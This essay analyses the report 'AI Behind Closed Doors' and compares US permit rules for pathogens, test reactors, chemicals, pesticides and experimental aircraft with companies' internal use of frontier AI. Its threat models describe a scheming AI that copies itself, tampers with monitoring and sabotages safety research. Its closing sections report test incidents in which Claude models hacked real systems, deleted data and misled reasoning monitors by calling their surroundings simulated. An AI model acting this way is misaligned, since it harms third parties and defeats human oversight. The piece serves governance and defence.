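# Matteo Pistillo on what other hazardous industries suggest for AI used inside the companies that build it

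## The question the report asked and how it chose its comparisons

Matteo Pistillo is a lawyer and researcher at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. He is the second of nine authors on *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report about the AI systems that companies use in-house. Much of product law takes effect when somebody sells something. The report's fifth chapter and part of its appendix cover exceptions: US rules on what people may do with a pathogen, a new chemical, a pesticide, a test reactor or an experimental aircraft before anyone offers a product for sale. Pistillo and his co-authors wanted to know whether such precedents could guide the use of AI inside the companies that build it.

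Pistillo came to the subject from commercial law, having handled international disputes at Cleary Gottlieb and specialised in technology regulation at Stanford Law School, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* page. He was already looking for precedents before he joined Apollo Research. While the EU was negotiating its AI Act, he analysed earlier codes of practice, according to *Matteo Pistillo*, a profile from the Institute for Law & AI. Apollo's *About Apollo* page now gives his title as Member of Governance Staff. The governance team also draws on other industries in its separate proposal for handling AI incidents, which is modelled on practice in nuclear power, aviation and biosafety and appears in Apollo's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts*. The report and its arguments are the joint work of nine authors, with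 Charlotte Stix, Apollo's chief governance officer, as the contact.

### Use before sale

The report defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use only within the organisation that developed it. A small specialised tool would meet that definition, so the report covers only the most advanced systems with broad capabilities. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish internal deployment from development. On their account, internal deployment begins once the system performs tasks and produces value for the company, so engineers who are still building a tool have not yet deployed it.

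Public evidence of companies using their own AI internally before release was limited in 2025. Stix and colleagues noted that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and that an Anthropic employee recalled having a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

This period is a concern for people outside the company partly because a developer may run a system in-house without the safeguards it adds for customers. Developers already experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. An internal system may also have permissions that no customer's copy has. It might read the company's code, launch jobs on its computing clusters, or even alter its own training and the monitoring meant to catch its misbehavior. The most valuable job a company can give such a system is AI research, where it helps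 build a more capable successor that then takes over the research.

The authors admit that they were speculating about safeguards and permissions, since they had no inside view of any company. On research, events have caught up with them. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, reported that Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26% of that company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. (Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo and is one of the report's nine authors.)

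To illustrate how fast AI progress could become, the report starts from an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. If AI researchers raised that factor to nine, the gain after *t* years would be 9^*t* instead of 3^*t*. Since 9^0.5 = 3, a year of progress at the old pace would take six months. The report calls this tripling the rate of progress, though in the ordinary sense of speed it is a doubling. The factor of nine is assumed rather than forecast, but even this modest speedup would leave less time to test each new system before the next one replaces it.

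The report concentrates on two threats. In the first, a company loses control of a scheming AI system that it uses for AI research. The system appears to behave well while it secretly copies itself, tampers with its monitoring and sabotages the safety research that might expose it, until nobody can control it. The second threat does not require the AI to misbehave. If a company's AI improves itself mainly through better software, outsiders see no new data centres or surge in hardware purchases, and a few people could gain capabilities that rival a state's without anyone noticing. The most extreme outcome the report considers is a coup against an elected government. It sets aside theft of a model by a foreign state and misuse by a rogue employee, though it describes both as important.

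### Why a check at the point of sale comes too late

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had made the basic argument three months earlier, in a January 2025 post titled *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. The post starts from familiar safety checks, such as crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices. These products mainly endanger the consumer, so a check just before sale comes in time. METR argued that powerful AI is different because a company can endanger people who are not its customers merely by holding the model or using it in-house. Thieves may steal the model, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue goals of its own while engineers are still training it. A test just before release cannot undo harm from earlier internal use, and it does little to prevent theft at any stage.

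Pistillo notes in a footnote to the post that when a company stops using a model, it also stops the risks that come from use, but someone can still steal the trained model. Possessing a model is therefore a hazard even when nobody is running it, and this is where AI most resembles a pathogen.

METR then made the comparison that the report would develop, in a single sentence. METR said that society requires people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology to take strong security measures long before deployment, and it wanted the same for developers of AI that could automate AI research or build advanced bioweapons. It cited no regulation and did not say which pathogens the rules cover or what a laboratory has to prove to whom. Stix and colleagues, who cite the post several times, looked up these details in the regulations.

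Kwon and Casper later traced the gap in AI law to assumptions that legislators took from product regulation: that development finishes before deployment starts, that risk comes from outside use, and that duties begin at market entry. They also note that after a public release, regulators can learn from users' complaints, researchers' tests, journalists' reports and competitors looking for faults, whereas with internal use they learn only what the company chooses to disclose.

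Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that recent incidents support the point about timing. It writes that tests of a model's final version could not have caught these incidents, including one involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, because the incidents arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it wants to do the earlier testing itself, as an evaluator working inside the companies.

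### From seven industries to three

Chapter 5 starts with seven industries: biological agents and toxins, new chemicals, new pesticides, research reactors, experimental aircraft, new drugs and new medical devices. It first narrows these to the ones where an accident would most resemble the AI disasters the report is concerned with, using four criteria: the harm should be severe, reach widely, spread fast and be hard to remedy. It then keeps only cases in which people can use a dangerous new product before its release and a government agency oversees that use. Three case studies remain: the possession and use of pathogens and toxins, research and test marketing of new chemicals (test marketing means supplying a limited amount to a limited number of possible customers before full commercial sale), and the testing of new pesticides.

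The report puts reactors and aircraft in the appendix on the grounds that their accidents usually stay more local than the release of a toxic chemical into the air and the water supply. This seems right for aircraft but a little odd for reactors, because the report judges AI by its worst case and reactors by their usual accidents.

The report has no case study of drugs or medical devices and doesn't separately explain why, and its reference list includes no Food and Drug Administration rules. The reason may be that a bad experimental drug harms the people who take it but not those around them. Writers on this subject disagree most about clinical trials. METR counted device trials among the consumer checks that are inadequate for AI. Kwon and Casper use drug trials, along with the inspectors stationed at nuclear plants, as a model of early oversight, because drug companies must submit trial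 protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing. Drug trials as they describe them would easily pass the report's last filter and could fail only on the four criteria.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses two other models, clinical research and civil aviation, neither of which appears in the main text of chapter 5. It is about independent evaluation and sharing information about incidents, so how far an accident spreads hardly matters to the choice. It also concedes that the analogies are imperfect, because AI capabilities change quickly and people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the report for lessons from pathogens, reactor research and new medical devices, although the report does not include a study of medical devices.

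The four criteria are also limited because they describe the damage but not its cause. A chemical spill and a scheming AI might both spread fast and be hard to clean up, but only the AI could behave better while an inspector is watching. The comparison with the seven industries is even weaker for the second threat, where the AI may work exactly as its owner intends and the danger is what the owner can do with it.

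### Three findings and a filter

The authors draw three general findings from the case studies:

1. Where people have access to a dangerous product before its release, government agencies oversee what they do with it, in some cases including mere possession.
2. The agencies usually do this through permits or licences, which an applicant obtains by showing, with risk assessments and the results of earlier tests, that the planned activity is safe.
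3. The holder may then do only what the permit covers. A firm that test-markets a chemical, for example, must keep to the quantity and the number of people it declared in advance.

The second finding needs the word "usually" because a firm that makes small quantities of a new chemical only for research does not have to apply for a permit.

The first finding is weaker than it looks, because the authors had already excluded any case in which use before release goes unsupervised. The remaining cases were bound to show supervision, whatever is true of other industries. The appendix doesn't help much. The authors say that reactors and aircraft confirm their conclusions, but both came from the same initial list and are among the first examples of strict regulation anyone would name.

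Finding out whether rules of this kind are the norm would require listing hazardous products by their danger alone, then counting how many a company may use in-house without asking for permission. AI would count as unsupervised, according to the authors. The survey doesn't show whether it would be a rare exception or one of many.

The findings about permits and their limits are more convincing. Agencies could have supervised early use in other ways, such as requiring reports after accidents or leaving the matter to lawsuits. They often require evidence of safety in advance instead, and this is a real finding about these industries, though it rests on five hand-picked cases.

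How much the choice of comparisons matters depends on what they are meant to show. A single working precedent is enough to answer the objection that governments have no business supervising private research before there is a product to regulate, or would not know how, and the report supplies several. The report asks "if and to what extent" precedents exist, and it settles the "if". Its conclusion goes further, stating that the absence of robust governance for internal deployment "does not reflect the state of the art in other safety-critical industries". This is fair as a claim about best practice, but the survey provides no support for it as a claim about usual practice.

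All five sets of rules are also American and federal, even though the report's chapter on AI law covers the European Union as well. Four agencies administer the rules, which date from 1956 for reactors to 2005 for pathogens according to the report's citations, so the preference for permits is not confined to one agency or decade. It could still be particular to American administrative law, and other countries may supervise the same kinds of laboratories differently. This hardly matters for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, because they already work under American law. A regulator in Brussels or Beijing would have to make the case from local rules.

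A more serious gap is that the report relies almost entirely on the text of the regulations. It describes what the rules require of a laboratory or manufacturer before it starts work, but does not examine how often agencies reject applicants, how closely inspectors check afterwards, or whether the rules have prevented accidents.

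## Pathogens and test reactors: permission before the work begins

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the US government lists as potentially severe threats to people, animals or crops. It is illegal for a laboratory even to store one without federal registration. A company needs permission to build a test reactor and further permission to start it up. These are the two cases in which the law applies to the laboratory itself. For pathogens, the government also publishes enough figures to show how the rules work in practice.

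### Getting permission to hold a pathogen

The rules for pathogens that threaten people are in title 42, part 73 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Select Agents and Toxins*. They implement a 2002 bioterrorism law and apply to universities, companies and government laboratories, whoever pays for the work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture enforce them together through the Federal Select Agent Program.

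The requirements depend on the list in part 73, which in August 2026 had 44 entries, including Ebola virus, smallpox virus, the plague bacterium and ricin. Officials consider how easily an agent spreads, whether a treatment exists, how easy the agent is to produce and how readily someone could alter its genes, according to a December 2024 rule in the Federal Register. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) added the SARS coronavirus to the list and designated a top tier of agents that would do the most damage if misused. A January 2025 revision removed three species of *Brucella*, which had been the agents most often registered with the CDC.

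An organisation that wants to hold a listed agent applies for a certificate of registration (§ 73.7). The certificate covers one physical location, named agents and stated activities, and lasts up to three years. The organisation must appoint a Responsible Official, who works on site and is responsible for compliance. It also needs approval before changing anything in its registration, such as the rooms it uses or the purpose of the work. The Federal Select Agent Program approved 960 of these amendments in 2024, and 551 of them revised a description of the work.

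New applicants can wait a long time. The program had 15 applications to consider in 2024. It approved seven, one of which dated from 2019. Applicants withdrew two, and six were still pending at the end of the year. The program reported no outright rejections.

The government must also approve each person who will have access to an agent (§ 73.10), including anyone who could get hold of one, such as a person with a key to the freezer. The FBI searches its records for anything that legally disqualifies the person, such as a serious criminal conviction or illegal drug use. At the end of 2024 there were 8,902 approved people, and the FBI had ruled out 18 during the year. For top-tier agents, the laboratory must also judge each person's suitability before they get access and for as long as they have it. Anyone who works unescorted with smallpox needs a Top Secret clearance. An AI company could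 vet its employees in much the same way, but some users of an internal AI system may be other AI systems, which can't be vetted with a criminal records check.

The laboratory must then write three plans. The security plan (§ 73.11) covers locks, inventories and computer systems. The biosafety plan (§ 73.12) describes the hazards of each agent and how staff will contain it, and the incident response plan (§ 73.14) covers theft, leaks, fires and similar emergencies. Staff must review each plan and hold a drill at least once a year. Stix and colleagues describe these duties correctly but get several section numbers wrong, citing § 73.11 for the biosafety plan, § 73.12 for the incident response plan and § 73.4, which is a list of agents, for the duty to register.

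Inspectors may arrive without notice and copy any relevant records (§ 73.18). They carried out 196 inspections in 2024, when 230 organisations held registrations. A laboratory must report any theft, loss or release immediately (§ 73.19). If the government suspends or revokes a laboratory's registration, the laboratory must stop work at once, secure the agents and follow official instructions for disposing of them.

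### Separate permission for certain experiments

Registration alone does not entitle a laboratory to do every experiment it might want to do with an agent. Under § 73.13, three kinds need separate approval:

- making an agent resistant to a drug when it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally, if the change could make the disease harder to control
- building DNA that carries the genes for an extremely lethal toxin, which in practice means botulinum toxin
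- combining the original SARS virus with the virus that causes COVID-19 in ways that transfer the genes behind SARS's severity.

The government sets conditions when it approves such an experiment. Without approval, a laboratory may not even possess the results.

The report does not use § 73.13, though it may be the closest precedent for restricting what a company does with an AI system it already has. Under a similar rule, a company might be free to use a model for ordinary programming but need separate approval before letting the model change its own training or the software that monitors it. Stix and colleagues base their proposed limits for internal use partly on chemical test marketing, where the number of people is capped. Such a cap makes sense for a toxic chemical, because each extra person exposed could get hurt, but a single small team could do the most dangerous work with AI. The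 restrictions in § 73.13 depend on what the work could produce, which is a better guide to the danger.

It is hard to tell how much difference the section makes. The program received two requests in 2024, both to produce versions of botulinum toxin, and approved both. Its conditions may have made that work safer, and having to ask permission may have deterred other researchers, but the published figures can't show either effect. The section also works only if researchers can foresee what an experiment might produce. It is harder to foresee what a new AI system might do in a new job.

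### How well the rules have worked

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received no reports of theft, nine of losses and 273 of releases. One laboratory found its missing material, and the other eight losses resulted from poor record-keeping. "Release" is a broad term that includes a needlestick or a spill outside a safety cabinet. None of the 273 releases made anyone ill. In 2023 the program received 215 reports, and one worker fell ill but infected nobody else. The program says that since it began in 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory worker and caused no reported illness among the general public.

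This is a good record, although it relies heavily on laboratories reporting their own accidents. It is also unclear how much the rules contributed to it, because no similar group of research laboratories does the same work without them.

The figures for releases are more useful for the comparison with AI, because much of the exposure seems to happen before anyone knows what the hazard is. Of the 273 reports, 190 came from unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that test patients' samples. These accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment. One cause the program mentions is that staff handle a sample on an open bench and learn only later that it contained a select agent.

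Registered laboratories have had serious failures too. Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, used radiation to kill anthrax spores so that other laboratories could safely use them in research. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from one of these supposedly dead samples. Dugway had sent live spores to almost 200 laboratories over about twelve years. The radiation had not killed every spore, and Dugway's checks had missed the survivors. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

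The government tightened part 73 in January 2017. A laboratory must now have data showing that its method of killing an agent works, and it must test for survivors. The scientist in charge signs a certificate, which must accompany every shipment. If the method fails, the Responsible Official must find out why. These changes are sensible, but they came after an official registration and inspection programme had missed the problem for a dozen years.

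### A policy based on consequences

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new policy on "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which broadly means making a pathogen more harmful. The White House missed its first deadline (Reason, 2025) and released the policy in July 2026. Earlier federal policies relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas this one is based on the potential consequences of the research, according to Cobb (2026) in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. It bars federal support for work that leads to any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent spread more easily, weakening vaccines against it and recreating an extinct agent, according to Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

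A definition like this can cover an organism that nobody has thought to list, but it is harder to apply. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules for risky pathogen research, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The same article reports that about half of the 40 projects halted in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. AI regulators would face the same difficulty if they defined dangerous uses by their possible results.

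The policy also works through grants. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that it covers only federally supported research for now, and that a working group will consider what to do about private research. Grant conditions would have little effect on AI companies that fund their own research. Part 73 is the better model here because it also covers privately funded work. About 17% of the organisations registered in 2024 were commercial.

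### Test reactors

A company needs permission in two stages, first to build a reactor and then to run it. Under part 50 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, as they stood when the report came out, the company first applies for a construction permit with a preliminary safety analysis report, which describes the site, the planned design and how the reactor would perform in an accident. It then needs an operating licence, which requires a final safety analysis report and a physical security plan. The licence limits how the reactor may run and specifies which events the operator has to report. The commission's inspectors visit during and after construction.

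Kairos Power, which is developing a reactor cooled by molten salt, went through the first stage with Hermes, a test reactor in Tennessee that will not generate electricity. Kairos applied for a construction permit in 2021 and got it in December 2023, but the permit did not allow the company to run the reactor.

For AI, the first stage would correspond to permission before training, when the dangerous product does not yet exist. The report's main proposals all apply later, when companies would test a finished system before using it. Deciding whether to grant permission before training would be harder for AI than for a reactor, because engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behavior from its design, while AI developers know much less in advance about what a model will be able to do.

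The rules on later changes may be easier to adapt to AI. The operator of a licensed reactor can alter equipment or run a new experiment without prior approval if the change stays within what the safety analysis covers. It needs approval first if, for example, the change could cause a type of accident that the analysis did not consider (§ 50.59). Kwon and Casper point out that companies can continuously retrain internal AI systems and connect them to other systems, and that the AI laws they studied leave it unclear which changes call for a new assessment. A test like the one for reactors would give companies a workable way to decide. Seeking approval for every change, as pathogen laboratories do, would be impractical for a system that changes every week.

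Kwon and Casper cite as a model the resident inspectors who work on site at power plants. Research and test reactors have no resident inspectors. Inspectors visit the larger ones about once a year and the smaller ones about every two years. The precedent for resident inspectors therefore comes from commercial operation, not from testing before sale. It may still suit a large AI company, since an AI system that does research around the clock is in some ways more like a working power plant than a small university reactor.

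Occasional inspections have not prevented every accident. In February 2021 a fuel element overheated and partly melted at the National Institute of Standards and Technology's test reactor in Maryland, because staff had not latched it properly after refuelling. The reactor stayed shut until the commission let it restart in 2023. This power to keep a facility closed is much of what a licence adds to inspections.

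The licensing system has been changing. In May 2025 President Trump told the commission to overhaul its rules and told the Department of Energy to set up a pilot programme for test reactors outside the national laboratories. Companies in the programme need the department's authorisation instead of a licence from the commission. Congress created the commission in the 1970s partly because its predecessor both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the Department of Energy also promotes nuclear power. Companies still need permission before they start, so the report's basic point still holds, but the United States is a less convincing example of independent oversight than it was when the report was written.

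### Unknown abilities and easy copies

Officials can put plague on a list of dangerous pathogens because scientists have studied it for more than a century. A reactor's designers can work out how much radioactive material it will hold, and that amount limits how bad an accident could be. But a company that has just trained a new AI model doesn't know what the model can do or how much harm it could cause. A list of dangerous models would be out of date as soon as somebody trained another one.

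Regulators could list dangerous abilities instead of particular models and require companies to test for them. Stix and colleagues propose a similar, voluntary approach in which companies would test a system before using it internally and take precautions if the results crossed a tripwire, a level set in advance.

Part 73 already has a rule like this, which strengthens the reply. A hospital laboratory does not have to register just because a patient's sample might contain a select agent. But once it identifies one, it must report the find, secure the sample and, in most cases, destroy it or transfer it to a registered laboratory within seven days (§ 73.5). An AI company could likewise have a few days after a worrying test result to tell the government, secure the model and either apply for permission or stop using it.

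Under another provision, the government can exempt a weakened strain of a pathogen, but the exemption ends if somebody restores its virulence (§ 73.3). By the same logic, a model cleared with its safeguards in place would need new clearance if staff removed them.

Testing would still be a weaker basis for regulation than a list of known pathogens. The hospital figures suggest that the period before a pathogen is identified can be the riskiest, so a company would need to guard a new model carefully even before it had any test results. Tests at Dugway wrongly reassured staff for years that anthrax spores were dead, and testing a scheming AI system could be harder still because it might deliberately hide an ability. A company could reasonably be required to seek permission after a bad result, but it should keep basic security in place whatever the tests show.

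Copying is the harder problem. Pathogens also multiply, so a thief needs only one vial. Part 73 controls places and containers: each certificate covers a single location, freezers have locks, and staff keep an inventory so that they notice a missing vial. But someone who copies a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A company would have to watch who opens the file and how much data leaves its network. The computer security part of § 73.11 is more useful here, since it requires laboratories to give each user only the access their job needs and to change it when the job changes.

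Ending permission is difficult for the same reason. A laboratory that leaves the select agent program must document that it destroyed its stock or transferred it to another registered laboratory. An AI company could delete every known copy of a model, but it would struggle to prove that no others existed.

Biology has a similar problem. Part 73 covers DNA that can produce an infectious select agent virus, but it does not list genetic sequence information, and someone who has the sequence might order the DNA from a supplier. A new U.S. policy on screening such orders covers only federally funded science, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. The Initiative wants Congress to extend screening to everyone else.

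## Chemicals, pesticides and experimental aircraft: permission to test outside the laboratory

A laboratory needs federal permission to keep plague bacteria in a freezer. The rules for new chemicals, pesticides and aircraft are looser. A firm can usually develop one of these on its own premises without asking the government, and needs permission only to supply the chemical to possible customers, spray the pesticide on a large field or fly the aircraft. Stix and colleagues describe these permissions but leave out two exemptions for laboratory work. The omission matters because a company that uses an AI system in-house could argue that the system is still in the laboratory.

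### New chemicals

A firm that plans to make a new chemical for commercial purposes normally has to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first. There are separate exemptions for research and for test marketing.

A firm can use the research exemption, § 720.36 in title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, without applying for it. The firm must make the chemical only in small quantities and solely for research and development, and a technically qualified person must use it or supervise its use. "Small" means no more than the research reasonably needs, so there is no fixed limit. The firm must also review what it already knows about the health risks, such as bad reactions among people exposed to the chemical or warnings from a supplier, but it does not have to run new tests. The report's summary calls this review a health risk assessment, which makes it sound more demanding than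 it is. If the firm finds a possible risk, it must tell everyone who works with the chemical, for example by labelling containers or putting up notices.

EPA does not check any of this in advance. According to EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA*, a firm that claims the exemption must be able to prove that it qualifies and may not distribute the chemical to consumers.

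The firm can skip even the review of known risks if it meets three conditions in § 720.36(b)(2) of EPA's *Exemption for research and development*. All the work must take place in a laboratory, staff must control exposure through "prudent laboratory practices for handling chemical substances of unknown toxicity", and the firm may send the chemical only to other such laboratories, except for disposal. The rule defines a laboratory as a contained research facility that uses fairly small amounts of chemicals, does not use them for production, and keeps them in containers that one person can easily handle. A chemist can therefore work with a new compound without knowing how toxic it is, as long as the precautions allow for the possibility that it is dangerous.

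The report leaves out this waiver. It also wrongly labels the research covered by § 720.36 "non-commercial". Non-commercial research by universities, government bodies and independent non-profit institutes comes under a different provision, § 720.30(i), which exempts it without any of these conditions. The duties in § 720.36 apply to research with a commercial aim, and a firm may charge other researchers for the chemical. This makes the precedent more relevant to AI companies, whose research is also commercial, but it is a precedent for letting a company do its research without asking permission first.

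Test marketing does require an application. The firm must show that supplying possible customers will not present an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. J. J. Keller (2022), a compliance publisher, reproduces the list of what the firm should submit under § 720.38:

- all existing data on health and environmental effects or, if there are none, a discussion of the likely toxicity based on the chemical's structure and on similar chemicals
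- the maximum quantity it will make
- the maximum number of people it will supply
- the maximum number of people who may be exposed, with how they would be exposed and for how long
- how long the test will last, and how it differs from both research and full commercial production.

EPA has 45 days to decide. It must publish its reasons and can add restrictions of its own.

Test marketing a chemical does require advance permission, but it is an odd precedent for internal deployment because the chemical leaves the firm. The nearest equivalent in AI is a trial with selected customers. The report's definition of internal deployment covers only in-house use, so it excludes such a trial. In chapter 5 Stix and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any use before public release, and test marketing fits only this looser meaning. The research exemption is the chemical rule that best matches the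 report's definition.

### New pesticides

A firm may not sell or distribute a pesticide until EPA has registered it, and EPA wants extensive testing first. An experimental use permit lets the firm test an unregistered product in the field, often with commercial equipment.

EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* explains how to apply for permission to test. The firm describes the pests and crops, the dose and total amount, the acreage in each state, the dates and the people who will do the work. It also submits the results of its earlier tests, which should cover effects on the pest, on other plants and animals near the site, and on the environment. If the product is unregistered, the firm adds the full formula, any toxicity data it has, and information on how fast residues break down, which helps determine when workers can safely return to a treated field.

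The permit then limits what the firm can do. Only approved participants may receive the pesticide, and its label must carry the words "For Experimental Use Only". EPA usually issues permits for one or two years. The firm needs an amendment to move acreage from one state to another, and it must send EPA a final report within 180 days of the permit's expiry.

Under § 172.3, a firm is presumed not to need a permit to test a pesticide in a laboratory or greenhouse, or in small field trials on up to 10 acres of land or one acre of water. Stix and colleagues cite this section, but their conclusion that testing before sale "cannot commence" until the manufacturer has a permit is too broad. The text on FindLaw does attach conditions. Nobody running the test may expect to benefit from the pest control. Any food crop must be destroyed or fed only to experimental animals, unless the government has already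 set a legal limit for residues of the pesticide or decided that none is needed. A firm may not treat water that people drink, swim in or use for irrigation.

Suppose a firm has invented a chemical that might kill a beetle that attacks maize. The firm tests it first in the laboratory, then in a greenhouse, then on 9 acres and finally on 50.

| Step | Must EPA agree first? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bench | No | The firm makes small amounts solely to find out whether the chemical works as a pesticide, so even the duties in § 720.36 do not apply |
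| Greenhouse | No | § 172.3 presumes that greenhouse tests need no permit |
| 9-acre trial | Normally no | The trial is under 10 acres, the firm destroys the maize, and nobody relies on the chemical to protect a crop |
| 50-acre trial | Yes | The trial is over the limit, so the firm needs an experimental use permit unless EPA specifically decides otherwise |

The firm therefore needs the government's agreement at the fourth step, after it has already sprayed the chemical outdoors. It could reach that point sooner than it expects, because the 10-acre limit is a cumulative total for each pest. A second 9-acre trial against the same beetle would bring the total to 18 acres and require a permit. A 9-acre trial on maize would also require one if a farmer was counting on the chemical to save the crop. EPA can also demand a permit for a particular test that would normally be exempt, after giving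 the developer a chance to object.

Some small tests also require a permit. A firm needs one to test a swimming pool disinfectant in working pools, although a pool covers far less than an acre, and EPA generally requires one for testing a cockroach killer in people's homes. Both tests take place where people swim or live, so their size is a poor guide to the risk.

EPA is also wary of living pesticides, such as genetically altered microbes, because they can multiply after release. Developers must notify EPA before certain small trials of these pesticides, and EPA then decides whether to require a permit. This is probably the most useful pesticide rule for AI. An acreage limit works for a chemical because the damage depends on how much is sprayed, but a microbe can spread beyond the plot, and an AI system that can copy itself might spread from a single computer.

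### Experimental aircraft

Aviation has no equivalent of the 10-acre allowance. A manufacturer can design a new aircraft and test its parts on the ground without an experimental certificate, but it needs one from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it starts flight tests.

eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates*, part of the government's online edition of the regulations, lists the purposes for which the FAA issues experimental certificates (§ 21.191 of title 14). They include research and development, crew training, air racing and market surveys. The applicant must state the purpose, estimate the number of flights or the time needed, and identify the areas where it will fly (§ 21.193). After inspecting the aircraft, the FAA can ask for any other information it needs to protect the public. A certificate for research lasts at most three years before renewal.

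Section 91.319, reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Aircraft Having Experimental Certificates*, limits how experimental aircraft may be flown. The operator may use the aircraft only for the purpose on the certificate and must tell anyone on board that it is experimental. The aircraft must also stay within an area assigned by the FAA until the operator has shown that it is controllable throughout its normal speeds and manoeuvres and has no hazardous characteristics. Stix and colleagues present this temporary restriction as a lasting one. Even after it ends, the aircraft may not fly over densely populated areas unless the FAA makes an exception. A separate rule in eCFR's *Flight test areas* confines flight tests to open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic.

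The permission widens as evidence comes in. A manufacturer that wants to use the aircraft for sales demonstrations must normally have flown it for at least 50 hours first. An AI company could similarly start a new model on a few tasks in an isolated environment and give it more access as its record grows. A test pilot can stay over the sea, but a safe place to start is harder to find for a model that needs the internet to do its job, because an open connection lets it reach a hospital's server as easily as a test server.

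### Whether an AI system is still in the laboratory

People who think the government should leave in-house AI research alone can cite the laboratory exemptions. A chemical firm doesn't have to tell EPA when it makes an untested compound, and the laboratory waiver expressly allows for unknown toxicity. By that standard, an AI company should not need a permit just because it doesn't know what its new model can do. Using one model to help develop another might also qualify as research, because the chemical statute covers research on the new chemical "or another substance", including research to develop a product.

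This is a good argument against requiring permission for all internal use. It is much weaker when the AI system can affect anything outside the experiment, because the exemptions depend on containment. The chemist's compound stays in a flask, in a facility that isn't producing anything with it. An internal AI system may have internet access, through which it can reach other people's computers. Even without an internet connection, it may hold company credentials that let it change software customers rely on.

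If an AI system helps to train its successor, any fault it introduces could outlast the experiment. Chemical law partly addresses this problem. A firm may process leftover research material into other commercial chemicals, but if one of those is new, the firm normally has to notify EPA before making it. But an AI company that kept the successor in-house could claim the research exemption again, and again for every later generation.

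The pesticide rules suggest a simpler test, which is whether anyone expects to benefit. Kwon and Casper say internal deployment begins when a system does useful work for the company. Similarly, a small field trial loses its exemption when somebody relies on the pesticide to control pests. Regulators could easily apply this test to AI, but it would cover much harmless work, such as summarising meeting minutes. Containment is a better test because it is more closely tied to the danger, though it is harder to verify.

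In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told to find a piece of secret information on a target computer and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Another, Claude Opus 4.7, mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.

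These were tests with the usual safeguards against hacking deliberately switched off, so they are poor evidence of how the same models behave in everyday work. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. But the incidents are more troubling for the containment argument because they happened in tests. A test in a sealed environment is the closest thing in AI to laboratory bench work, and a laboratory exemption would cover it first. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, which supports the case for exempting contained research. But the company believed it had containment, and if it could have exempted itself on that basis, all four tests would have gone ahead without any outside check.

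To claim that an internal use is contained, a company should therefore need more than a description of the intended set-up. The most useful evidence would be:

- **The results of attempts to get out.** Somebody who did not build the environment should try to reach the internet and other company systems from inside it, before the model starts work and again after any change. A basic check of this kind would probably have found Anthropic's configuration error.
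- **A full list of what the system can change.** This should include its credentials, the programs it can launch and whatever those programs can reach.
- **A record of where its output goes.** Code that a person reads and then deletes is contained in a way that code added to a product is not. The record should also cover any output that goes into training another model.
- **Proof that staff would notice an escape.** Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, and the company found it only in August. A company could stage a harmless escape and measure how long its staff take to spot it.

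Monitors need testing too. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated and the monitor treated this as true.

Evidence that a model behaves well should count for less. Anthropic simulated part of the Mythos 5 scenario, and that model was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This is a clear improvement, but Anthropic is cautious about how well simulation results carry over to the real world. A chemist's precautions are meant to work even if the compound is poisonous, and an AI company should likewise show that its containment would hold if the model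 tried to get out.

Some cases would not require this evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took several unauthorised actions online. A company that connects an internal system to the open internet in the same way could not plausibly call it contained.

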